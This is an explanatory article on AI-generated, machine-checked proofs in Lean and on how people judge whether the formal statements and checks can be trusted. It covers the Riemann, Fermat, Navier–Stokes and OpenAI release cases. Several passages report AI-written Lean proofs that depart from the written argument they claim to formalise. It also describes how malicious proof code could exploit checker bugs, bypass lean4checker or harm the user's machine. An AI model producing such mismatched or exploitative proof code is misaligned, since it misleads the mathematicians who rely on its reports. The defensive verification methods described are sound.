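# Machine-checked proofs of research mathematics by AI: what counts as acceptance, and what forecasts can say about timing

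## What a machine-checked proof is, and what it can mean to accept one

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written as computer code, detailed enough for a program to confirm every step. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released such a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude, and released it as 17 million lines of code with no paper for human readers. One day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the checking software, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), though nobody had yet published a full explanation of why the hypothesis is true.

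### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ in a formal language. Each entry Aᵢ must either belong to a fixed set of axioms or follow from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". The last entry is the theorem. Checking such a list requires no insight, so a machine can do it. Nesterov (2026) gives this definition in *Can AI truly prove anything?* and adds that, to his knowledge, no mathematician ever tried to submit an article that strictly followed it. A normal paper leaves out most of the small steps, and the referee judges whether a competent reader could fill them in.

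A formal proof is written in a logical language, in enough detail for a program to check every step. The software for writing and checking such proofs is called a proof assistant. There are many proof assistants, including Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, mathematicians favour Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft.

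A formal proof of a serious theorem draws on a library, a shared store of definitions and theorems that other people have already formalised. Lean's main library is Mathlib, and human experts review what goes into it. Hales puts its size at nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code from over 700 contributors. An author who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard tool of analysis, can cite it from Mathlib. The library rests on axioms, which are statements that a formal proof assumes without proving.

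The kernel is the small program inside a proof assistant that decides whether a proof is valid. Most of Lean lies outside the kernel and helps people produce proofs that will pass it, so an honest mistake there does little harm. According to Lean's reference manual, the worst result of a bug in a proof-building command is a confusing error message. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to how such checking works, likewise says that one can ignore bugs in the software that searches for a proof and rely on the checker that examines the result. A proof that a language model finds after many failed guesses therefore faces the same final test as one written by a careful human.

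### A theorem in three lines

Here is a complete Lean theorem, adapted from Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the system's online textbook:

```
theorem both (A B : Prop) (ha : A) (hb : B) : A ∧ B ∧ A := by
  apply And.intro ha
  exact And.intro hb ha
```

This theorem is trivial, but it has all the parts of a more serious one. Everything before the sign `:=` is the statement. It introduces two propositions, A and B, and two assumptions: `ha`, that A is true, and `hb`, that B is true. The conclusion follows the last colon, and ∧ means "and". The full statement means that if A is true and B is true, then A and B and A are true.

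Everything after `:=` is the proof. The word `by` opens a series of commands, called tactics, that tell Lean how to construct the proof. `And.intro` is the rule that a proof of X and a proof of Y together make a proof of "X and Y". The first tactic applies that rule with `ha` as the first half, which leaves "B and A" still to prove. The second tactic supplies `hb` and `ha`, which completes the proof.

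These commands never reach the kernel. Lean first translates the file into a much simpler core language, a stage that Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes, and in the process the tactics produce a single expression, the proof term. The command `#print both` displays it:

```
fun A B ha hb => ⟨ha, ⟨hb, ha⟩⟩
```

This is a small function. Given A, B and their proofs `ha` and `hb`, it returns a pair containing `ha` and a second pair, `hb` with `ha`. The textbook chapter also has a longer version of the proof, which uses five tactics instead of two but yields exactly the same term. The number of lines in a formal proof therefore depends partly on how someone chose to write it.

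The kernel receives the term together with the statement and checks that they fit by working out types. In Lean every expression has a type. The number 7, for instance, has the type of natural numbers. Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* explains that a proposition is itself a type whose members are its proofs, so checking a proof means checking that an expression has the proposition as its type. In the example, `ha` has type A and `hb` has type B by assumption, so the inner pair has type "B and A". The whole term then has type "A and B and A", as the statement requires, and the kernel accepts it. If `hb` were in the first position, the term would give a proof of B where the statement requires a proof of A, and Lean would reject it.

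An author can also write `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean then accepts the theorem with a warning, and other theorems can use it. People who write long formal proofs routinely do this to lay out the structure first and fill in the missing proofs later. The word uses a special axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, as Lean's *Axioms* warns. A missing proof deep in the supporting results can be overlooked because, according to Lean's manual, the editor shows check marks beside a theorem even if an earlier result it depends on contains `sorry`.

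The command `#print axioms` exposes such holes, since it lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. A finished proof in ordinary mathematics should show at most three:

- choice, which lets a proof pick a member from any collection known to be non-empty;
- propositional extensionality, by which two propositions that imply each other count as equal;
- quotient soundness, by which related objects become equal once a construction has merged them.

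Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. Lean cannot check whether an added axiom is true, or even consistent with the rest. A user who declares a false axiom can prove that 2 = 5, and the kernel will accept the proof.

The kernel also cannot check whether a theorem's statement matches what its author meant. Someone who meant to prove "A and B and C" but typed the theorem above would get a valid proof of the wrong statement. Lean's manual therefore separates whether a theorem has a valid proof, which the kernel checks, from what its statement means.

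### Type theory as a foundation

Textbooks usually base mathematics on the ZFC axioms of set theory. Lean is based on type theory instead, so a mathematician may wonder whether a theorem in Lean is a theorem in the usual sense. Both foundations avoid a paradox that Bertrand Russell found in 1901. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves belongs to itself exactly if it does not. Ernst Zermelo responded with axioms that never produce such a set, and Russell sorted expressions into types so that the paradoxical definition becomes a grammatical error. To reassure readers about Lean's foundation, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Werner. *Sets in Types, Types in Sets* shows that ZFC can be translated into the calculus of inductive constructions, the family of type theories to which Lean's belongs, and that a version of that calculus can be translated back into ZFC. The second translation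 needs an extra assumption, a hierarchy of inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that the usual operations of set theory cannot reach them from below, and ZFC alone cannot prove that they exist.

Translations of this kind show that if one system is free of contradiction, so is the other. This is not enough to make a proof in one system convincing to someone who trusts the other. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, point out that ZFC is consistent exactly when ZFC plus the claim that ZFC is contradictory is consistent, yet a proof in the second theory would persuade nobody. They therefore proved a stronger result, which applies to any sentence about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, written in the natural way in both languages. Lean's type theory proves such a sentence exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals proves it. For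 example, anyone who accepts that set theory and has a valid Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, has to accept the conjecture too. The theorem covers a great deal of number theory but not all of mathematics. It leaves out statements about every function on the real numbers, for example.

### Formalising a known proof and finding a new one

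For most of the history of proof assistants, people wrote formal proofs by hand. Thomas Hales knew first-hand how much work this took. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, his theorem about the densest way to pack spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines. Autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates written mathematics into formal code and can turn a paper into a formal proof, has removed much of that labour.

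Hales says it became a practical tool in 2026. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. formalised the prime number theorem this way, though people had to step in whenever the AI got stuck. By March 2026 the company had formalised the proof of the best sphere packing in 24 dimensions, in about 500,000 lines, later cut to about 200,000. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines that its system had generated in 11 days.

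None of this gave mathematicians a new theorem. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, had completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, so the AI had a human argument to follow, and its formal version confirmed a result that number theorists had long accepted. Finding a proof is a different achievement from formalising one, but a new proof and its formalisation can be released together. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down under an external force came with a Lean formalisation. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was itself released as Lean code.

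The kernel checks a formalised version of a known proof the same way it checks a new proof that exists only as code, but the difference matters to anyone deciding what to believe. If someone found a misstated definition in the formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the formalisation would be wrong but the theorem would stand, because the written proof does not depend on the code. A new proof that exists only as code has no written proof to fall back on, so its standing depends entirely on the checks and on the formal statement expressing the intended theorem.

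### Four senses of acceptance

Accepting a proof can mean at least four things, which different people do for different reasons.

Certification, the narrowest form of acceptance, is a finding that a given formal statement has a valid formal proof. Anyone with the code and enough computing power can reproduce the finding. Certification has a date, and whether it has happened is a yes-or-no question.

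Mathematicians rely on a result when they use it in their own work. They usually do this without any certification, and often without having read the proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work requires, so people rely on authors they know and journals they trust. A formal proof gives them a reason to rely on a theorem by someone they don't know.

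Institutions recognize a result by publishing it in a journal or awarding it a prize, and correctness is only one of their criteria. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers who edited a special issue on proof assistants for the journal *Experimental Mathematics*, told the Simons Foundation that journals judge separately whether a paper's mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting. Lean can check only whether it is correct. It can certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, for example, but that result is not interesting enough to publish.

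Finally, understanding means that people know why the theorem is true. They can explain the main ideas, say where the proof uses each assumption, and perhaps apply the method to another problem. Digestion is the work of explaining a proof, simplifying it and connecting it to other mathematics until people understand it. Understanding develops gradually, and a few specialists may have it years before everyone else.

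The Riemann proof passed one mathematician's machine checks before he had finished explaining it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own machine checks of the code finished on 21 November without an error. A day later he posted a new draft of a guide for human readers, which he had written with the help of several AI systems. The 265-page draft still reduced the argument to thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

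Recognition also lagged. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, addressed the proof on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute holds that formal verification alone does not meet the prize rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and it must win broad acceptance. Mathematicians seemed likely to rely on the proof sooner. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of the first reactions, cites Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine*, who expected that if the code passed its checks, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

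## Whether the formal text says what the written mathematics says

A kernel checks a proof only against its formal statement, so somebody has to read that statement and judge whether it matches the theorem mathematicians have in mind (statement fidelity).

Kevin Buzzard was leading a formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem when Anthropic finished one first and asked him to look over its code. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, he lists four questions to ask about a Lean repository, especially one that AI wrote, before calling its theorem correct. He first asks whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper, and only then whether the code compiles.

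### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. Here is an attempt to state it in Lean, adapted from one of Buzzard's examples:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n x y z : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, the definition states that for all natural numbers n, x, y and z, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the definition because a statement can be well-formed without being true, but a proof of it would not compile. Adding the conditions `0 < x` and `0 < y` repairs the definition.

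This kind of mistake does little damage, because anyone who tries to prove the statement will get stuck and go looking for the reason. A slip in the other direction is worse. Suppose that someone remembers the condition about 0 but types x where y should be:

```
def Fermat' : Prop :=
  ∀ n x z : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → 0 < x → x^n + x^n ≠ z^n
```

This is true and easy to prove. The number of times that 2 divides zⁿ is a multiple of n, while for 2xⁿ it is one more than a multiple of n, so zⁿ and 2xⁿ cannot be equal. Lean would accept a short proof along these lines, and the file would compile without a warning even if the result were named "Fermat's Last Theorem".

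*Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, names these errors. The version with the repeated x is over-constrained, meaning that it covers less than the mathematician claims. The version that does not account for 0 is under-constrained, so it is too broad. A statement can also be vacuous, if nothing satisfies its hypotheses. The lecture's example is a bad formalisation of the fact that every prime above 2 is odd. It assumes that p is prime and that p = 4, then concludes that p is odd. No such p exists, so the theorem is valid but has no content.

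Vacuity is harder to spot when the hypothesis is less obviously impossible. The same lecture describes a project that formalised a paper on building all the elementary functions from a single operation. Two of its corollaries depend on an assumption for which the project gives no example, so the code doesn't show whether anything satisfies it. The project labels these corollaries as conditional, but a reader who checked only that the code compiles would miss this.

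Lean also has conventions that can mislead a translator. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib sets x/0 = 0 and log 0 = 0. On paper, exp(½ log x) is another way to write √x for positive x, and nobody would ask about x = 0. In Lean, the formula gives exp(0) = 1 at x = 0, although √0 = 0. People who work with Lean know about these default values, but a mathematician reading the code for the first time may well not.

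### The definitions under a statement

The Fermat example is short because it needs only natural numbers, addition and powers, which Mathlib already defines. Most research theorems involve more specialised objects. Understanding such a theorem requires reading the definition of each object in it, then the definitions those rely on, and so on down to definitions that are already trusted. An error in any of these definitions changes the theorem's meaning, even if the theorem statement itself looks correct.

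Sometimes the formal statement is easy to check. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the distribution of the primes, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, and they see little room for rigging. Mathlib also contains a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so the length of a proof has no fixed relation to how hard its statement is to read.

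The Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in algebraic geometry, is at the other extreme. It concerns which topological features of a space come from smaller spaces cut out by polynomial equations. Buzzard points to a proposed Lean statement of it, submitted to Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures. The statement depends on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. Mathlib still lacks several of the necessary ideas, including the cycle class map, which assigns a topological invariant to each of the smaller spaces. A reader would have to go through thousands of lines, none of them part of a proof, to know what the conjecture in the file is.

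His other case is the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as the primes are of whole numbers. The classification lists several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. The formal statement is in Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code, and its file imports more than 900 files from that library, totaling over 250,000 lines. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines, roughly 2 percent, contain the definitions that matter. These include the definitions of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib does not yet have. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

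### A proof as evidence for its definitions

Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence by far that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This sounds circular, because the kernel can't check whether the code's definition of "sporadic group" matches what mathematicians mean by the term.

The classification theorem states that every finite simple group is on a particular list. Suppose that the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, contains a slip and describes some other group. The real Monster would still be a finite simple group but would no longer be on the list, so the theorem would be false and could have no valid proof. The same goes for every other entry. A successful proof therefore rules out all omissions at once, which is a more thorough check than any human reviewer has made.

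It does not rule out a list that is too long. If a mistake made one of the definitions too broad, the theorem would be easier to prove. At the extreme, a family defined so loosely that it included every finite group would make the classification true but worthless. A second theorem, that every group on the list is simple, would rule this out. One might also expect a system searching for a proof to find such a large shortcut and produce a much shorter proof, but that is a guess about how these systems behave.

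Other theorems get less support from their proofs. If the definition of "solution" is too strict, the statement "this equation has no solution" becomes easier to prove, or even trivial if the definition is bad enough, so a proof is no evidence that the definition is right. Prior belief can also expose a bad formalisation. Mathematicians accepted the classification long before Axiom formalised it, so a false formal version would have stood out, but with a new theorem nobody knows beforehand whether the intended statement is true. A conjecture, like the Hodge statement, has no proof to support its formalisation.

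### The OpenAI release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about the form of the release beforehand, and put the papers in a public repository with a procedure for revising them. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counted 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and reported special cases of another 27 percent. Some of the papers build on each other. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other results in the release.

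Many of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the counts differ a good deal. The earliest count, 162, appeared in Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), a French news report.

| Source | Date | Items with Lean code | Share of 722 manuscripts | Share of 372 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actu Alt Plus | 8 October | 162 verified manuscripts | 22% | 44% |
| Leech and colleagues | 10 October | about 156 complete certificates | 22% | 42% |
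| Xena | 12 November | 290 theorems with some code | 40% | 78% |

Leech and colleagues gave only a percentage, 42, which is treated in the table as a share of the problems. If that is right, the two October counts nearly agree. Buzzard also wrote that "around 45%" of the papers had Lean code. That would be about 325 papers, but his own figure was 290. He may have rounded up or used the share of problems instead.

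The gap between roughly 160 in October and 290 in November still needs explaining. Part of it arises because Buzzard included code that covers only part of a paper. He estimated around 38 such cases, but excluding them still leaves about 250. Either OpenAI added code during those five weeks, or the sources differed in how they counted several papers on one problem.

Those 38 or so cases, about 13 percent of the 290, bear most directly on statement fidelity, because the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard's example is paper 194, which presents a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture. This conjecture, open since 1960, compares a numerical measure of two related rings. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. He calls that an impressive achievement in itself, but it is not Lech's conjecture. Posting on Mastodon, theHigherGeometer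 (2026) believed that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, which relates shapes to a kind of higher-dimensional algebra, has the same defect.

OpenAI never claimed that these files proved the headline theorems. It supplied some Lean code with each paper, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before finishing some of the formalisations. With 722 papers, a reader could easily see "Lean code included" and wrongly conclude "theorem verified". Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard still described the checking as unsystematic, though he had no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail.

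The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, take a much harsher view. They rank specification ahead of regress and utility among three structural faults of automated proof-solving, and call the release industrial pollution of mathematics. They are right to look for problems in specification, but a competent reader can find the fault in the 38 cases by comparing two statements, and someone did within weeks. The cases are therefore a reason not to trust the code without reading it, which is a more modest conclusion than theirs.

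OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is very weak evidence in favour of formal checking. If one error led to all three withdrawals, and 40 percent of the papers had code, an error landing at random would have missed the papers with code 60 percent of the time. The better reason to expect fewer sign errors in formalised results is that a kernel rejects a proof if a sign error makes a step invalid.

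Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims Lean has verified, but he regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He would not say that he knows OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them. For many of these papers the appeal is weaker than usual because it needs an authority who has compared the formal statement with the paper, and in November there was not always such a person.

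### Which Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations shows that a formal statement can match an official problem exactly and still miss what many specialists wanted. The prize problem asks whether a smooth fluid flow can blow up, meaning that its velocity becomes infinite at some point. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that a group of 10,000 AI agents found the blow-up, and that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

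According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the guide to the code repository, the main theorems hold for every positive viscosity (internal friction in the fluid). The first states that in ordinary three-dimensional space, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy lasts for all time. The second covers flows that repeat periodically in space. The two theorems correspond to alternatives C and D in the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem.

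Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, an article for *Scientific American*, that most experts think of the problem without an external force. They want to know whether a fluid can blow up from its own motion, but OpenAI's construction needs a very contrived force. Three mathematicians then proved that the blow-up disappears without the force, so the method cannot extend to the unforced case. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the Clay problem is settled but that the most important problem for these equations is not.

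Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description in 2000, included the option with a force, so OpenAI solved the problem as posed. The formal statement is faithful to the official text, so inspecting the Lean code would not have revealed anything wrong. The disagreement is over whether the official text captured the question people cared about. An AI system that searches for any proof of a given statement will take whichever option is easiest, and people who pose open problems may not have expected anyone to search so thoroughly.

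### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

An AI-generated result often comes with two proofs, one in English and one in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof often does not check the English one, though readers naturally assume it does.

Autoformalisation can mean two different tasks. In the first, someone already has a correct Lean statement of a theorem and a written proof of unknown quality. An AI system uses the written proof as a guide and revises its code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the statement, with no `sorry` and no extra axioms. In the second, the system must translate the whole text and preserve the meaning of every definition, lemma and step of the argument. Lean's acceptance is enough to show success at the first task, but not at the second.

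An AI asked to formalise a wrong proof may return a correct one instead. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of this fact, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and asked it to write the argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation. Anyone who took the code as a check on the written argument would have concluded that a wrong argument was right.

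In another test the written proof was correct, but the chatbot left out its main step and proved the theorem by a more direct calculation. We should expect this from a system that stops as soon as Lean accepts the code, because nothing rewards it for following the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

They then compared OpenAI's written proof for Navier–Stokes with its Lean version and found similar departures. One concerns a lemma about the operator N = (√2 − 1)∂₁ + ∂₂, which takes a particular combination of the two partial derivatives of a function F of two periodic variables. The lemma bounds what happens when one undoes N. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size of F and its derivatives up to order m. The two versions are:

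- written proof: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean proof: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The written argument breaks F into waves whose frequencies k are pairs of whole numbers. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of the wave at frequency k shrinks like |k| to the power −(m + 4). Undoing N can raise this exponent by one, and taking m derivatives of the result raises it by m more. This leaves |k|⁻³, and in two dimensions the sum of |k|⁻³ over all the frequencies is finite, which gives the bound. The Lean proof instead uses an auxiliary result that relies on |k|⁻⁴, so it needs one more derivative of F and gives a weaker estimate.

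The other mismatch is in a step towards proving that two solutions must coincide. The written proof bounds a pressure term using one measure of how far apart the solutions are. The Lean version proves a different bound, which includes a second measure. The paper cites a standard theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the code uses an easier special case. A plausible reason is that a theorem from the literature has to be formalised before Lean code can use it, which makes an easier substitute attractive.

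Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They conclude that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review, because its lemmas are not the ones that Lean checked. Two examples from a very long proof are enough to support that conclusion, but not to suggest that the written proof is bad. In the first example, the weaker estimate was evidently sufficient, since the Lean proof reached the same final theorem with it.

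A mismatch between the paper and the formal proof hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the blow-up happens, because a formal proof of the right statement establishes the result even if every page of the paper is wrong. It matters more to someone who wants to reuse the lemma with four derivatives in another problem, because Lean has checked only the version with five. And anyone hoping to learn from the paper why the equations blow up may be reading an explanation of a proof that nobody has checked.

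### A theorem about ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system could carry out the second task perfectly. They start with an author who picks a polynomial p in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ and defines N as the smallest n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is easy, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then N does not exist and r is undefined.

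This happens, for example, with p = x₁ + x₂ − n, which always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. A Lean translation still compiles, even though N has no value here. Mathlib's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so Lean takes N to be 0 and r to be 1, and confirms that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1.

To avoid the trap every time, a translator would have to know whether N exists. Logicians rank such questions in the arithmetical hierarchy by how many layers of "there is" and "for every" they contain. The question "Is there a step at which this program halts?" has one layer, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm answers it for all programs. N exists exactly when there is an n such that, for every choice of the x's, p is not zero, so the question of its existence has two layers. Each level of the hierarchy is strictly harder than the one below, so even a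 machine that could answer every halting question would fail on some questions with two layers.

The theorem is that, with nine or more of the x variables, deciding whether N exists is as hard as any question on the second level of the hierarchy. More elaborate definitions of the same type reach every higher finite level. This is why the paper claims that faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem, meaning any problem at a fixed finite level.

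The mathematics is sound, but it is easy to read too much into the claim. The theorem concerns a translator that must give the right answer for every member of an infinite family of definitions, most of which no author would ever write, so it does not show how often a system will mistranslate an actual paper. Human translators have no general method for these questions either. A translator could also keep the author's assumption as an explicit hypothesis, "if such an n exists, then the identity holds." This seems a reasonable reading of an author who took existence for granted, but the theorem excludes this option by requiring the translator either to produce a faithful translation or to declare that none is possible.

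The theorem doesn't affect the first task either. Once people have agreed on the formal statement, finding a proof of it involves no ambiguity, and Lean's acceptance establishes that the statement has been proved, to the extent that the checker is reliable.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest way to make a formal statement easier to trust is to put it in a short file of its own that imports only Mathlib, with `sorry` in place of the proof. A tool called Comparator then checks that the full solution proves the same statement, that every definition used in the statement is identical in both places, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. A human reader can judge the theorem from the short file alone, even if the full solution runs to millions of lines.

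OpenAI supplied files of this type. The one for the Lech paper shows both the benefit and the limit of the method. Because the statement stood by itself, a reader could see that it was Corollary 5.4. Comparator could not have flagged the problem, since it compares one Lean file with another and has no access to the paper. The method also works best when Mathlib already has the necessary definitions. For the Hodge conjecture, the file would need more than 10,000 extra lines.

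Where new definitions are unavoidable, one can test them by proving known facts about them. For example, M₁₁, the smallest sporadic group, is the only simple group with 7,920 elements. If someone proves in Lean that the group in the file is simple and has 7,920 elements, the definition must be right, however strange the code looks. For the Hodge conjecture, a natural test would be to prove the case that Solomon Lefschetz settled in the 1920s. If the new definitions were badly wrong, that proof would probably fail. For a theorem that some equation has no solution, it helps to prove that similar equations do have solutions under the same definition.

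Such tests are rarely as decisive as they are for M₁₁. They catch only the errors that somebody thought to test for, and somebody still has to read the test lemmas, which are themselves formal statements. But the lemmas are much shorter than the definitions, and a specialist who knows little Lean can often judge whether a list of tests is convincing.

The last resort is for experts to read the definitions. This is how Mathlib earned its reputation, but it is slow, and AI systems produce statements far faster than people can read them. Goedel-Prover's makers formalised 1.64 million problem statements for training, according to the lecture on auto-formalisation, and no group of experts is going to check those one by one.

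The best-documented attempt to use AI reviewers to check whether formal translations are faithful went badly. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, which it had checked for faithfulness mainly with other AI systems. Bastounis and colleagues quote members of the Lean community who examined the results. For one book, Meta's paper reported that the project had formalised 56 percent of the target statements, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single one without a fatal error and put the true figure at zero. Brian Nugent found that the parts of the algebraic geometry book that Meta's system had proved were exactly those already in Mathlib.

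These figures come from one critic's reading of one book and another critic's impression of a second, so they don't give a general error rate for autoformalisation. The systems of late 2026 are also stronger than those of the spring. The 13 percent of OpenAI's Lean files that miss the headline theorem is not an error rate either, since OpenAI did not present those files as translations of it. To estimate the rate properly, experts would need to compare a random sample of formal statements with their originals.

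Another approach, used by the formalisation project in the lecture, is to have an AI system translate the Lean code back into English and compare the result with the paper. This can reveal an obvious mismatch with little effort, and it helps readers who do not know Lean. But the translation may contain mistakes, as Bastounis and colleagues point out. A system that tends to read a definition the way its author intended could also describe the intended definition instead of the one in the code, hiding the error.

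Expert review is more manageable than the volume of new code suggests, because the same definitions recur. Once specialists have checked the 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups, every later theorem that uses those groups can rely on their work. Any mistake they miss, however, affects every theorem whose statement uses the faulty definition.

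## Whether the proof is valid: kernels, bugs and independent checkers

Once people agree that a formal statement is the right one, they still need to know that the code proves it. The kernel checks this, but the user sees a message that has passed through a lot of other software. The kernel can also have bugs.

How much this matters depends on where the proof came from. Lean's manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, whose code tries to mislead the user or exploit a bug. As a precaution, it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, without implying any intent to deceive. The manual then lists checks from weakest to strongest.

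### From compiling to comparing

The weakest check is whether the code compiles, which is the second of Buzzard's questions about a repository. Lean code can run commands while it compiles, so in theory AI-generated code could delete a user's files. Before compiling Anthropic's code for Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard therefore put it in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. Compiling can also take unusual resources, and his machine soon ran out of memory. He recalls on Xena that he told Anthropic he could make no claims about the code until he saw it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

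A successful build means that the kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem, given the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems that the proof uses. It rules out a forgotten case, a failed tactic or a `sorry` in the theorem's own proof, but not a false axiom or a `sorry` in an earlier theorem that the proof uses. The editor's check marks can also be wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) includes a screenshot of a nonsensical proof with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The cause was a bug in how Lean handles text, not in the kernel's logic.

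Code can also compile but prove less than its author hoped. Grechuk (*Understanding output of Lean web interface*, 2025) asked other Lean users how to tell whether an AI-written proof was valid. The AI system Aristotle had spent about 30 hours formalising his proof that y² + x³y + z³ + 3 is never 0 for integers x, y and z. Lean's web page returned 36 messages, which he thought were hints, but he wasn't sure. Other users pointed out that the theorem took two facts from number theory as hypotheses, so the code proved, at best, that the expression is never 0 if both facts hold.

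`#print axioms` would not have exposed those two hypotheses, because a hypothesis is part of the statement and not an axiom. The three standard axioms appear in its output as `Classical.choice`, `propext` and `Quot.sound`. `propext` lets a proof replace "n is even" with "n² is even" wherever it occurs, and `Quot.sound` lets it treat 1 and 13 as the same hour on a 12-hour clock.

Another name to look for is `Lean.trustCompiler`, which means that Lean compiled a calculation into machine code, ran it and took the answer as true. This is much faster than having the kernel work through the calculation, but a mistake in the compiler could then produce a false theorem. Checkers outside Lean cannot check such a proof because they do not have Lean's compiler, so a proof that uses this shortcut cannot pass the stronger checks.

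The next check is to replay the proofs. When Lean compiles a project, it stores the results in files, and a tool called lean4checker reads those files and sends every theorem through the kernel again. This catches theorems that got into a file without being checked by the kernel, either because of a bug in how Lean handles parallel work or because someone's code inserted them. But the tool assumes the files are correctly formatted, so an attacker could still get past it with a malformed one. Hostile code could also have tampered with the computer during compilation, in which case no check on the same machine is very reliable.

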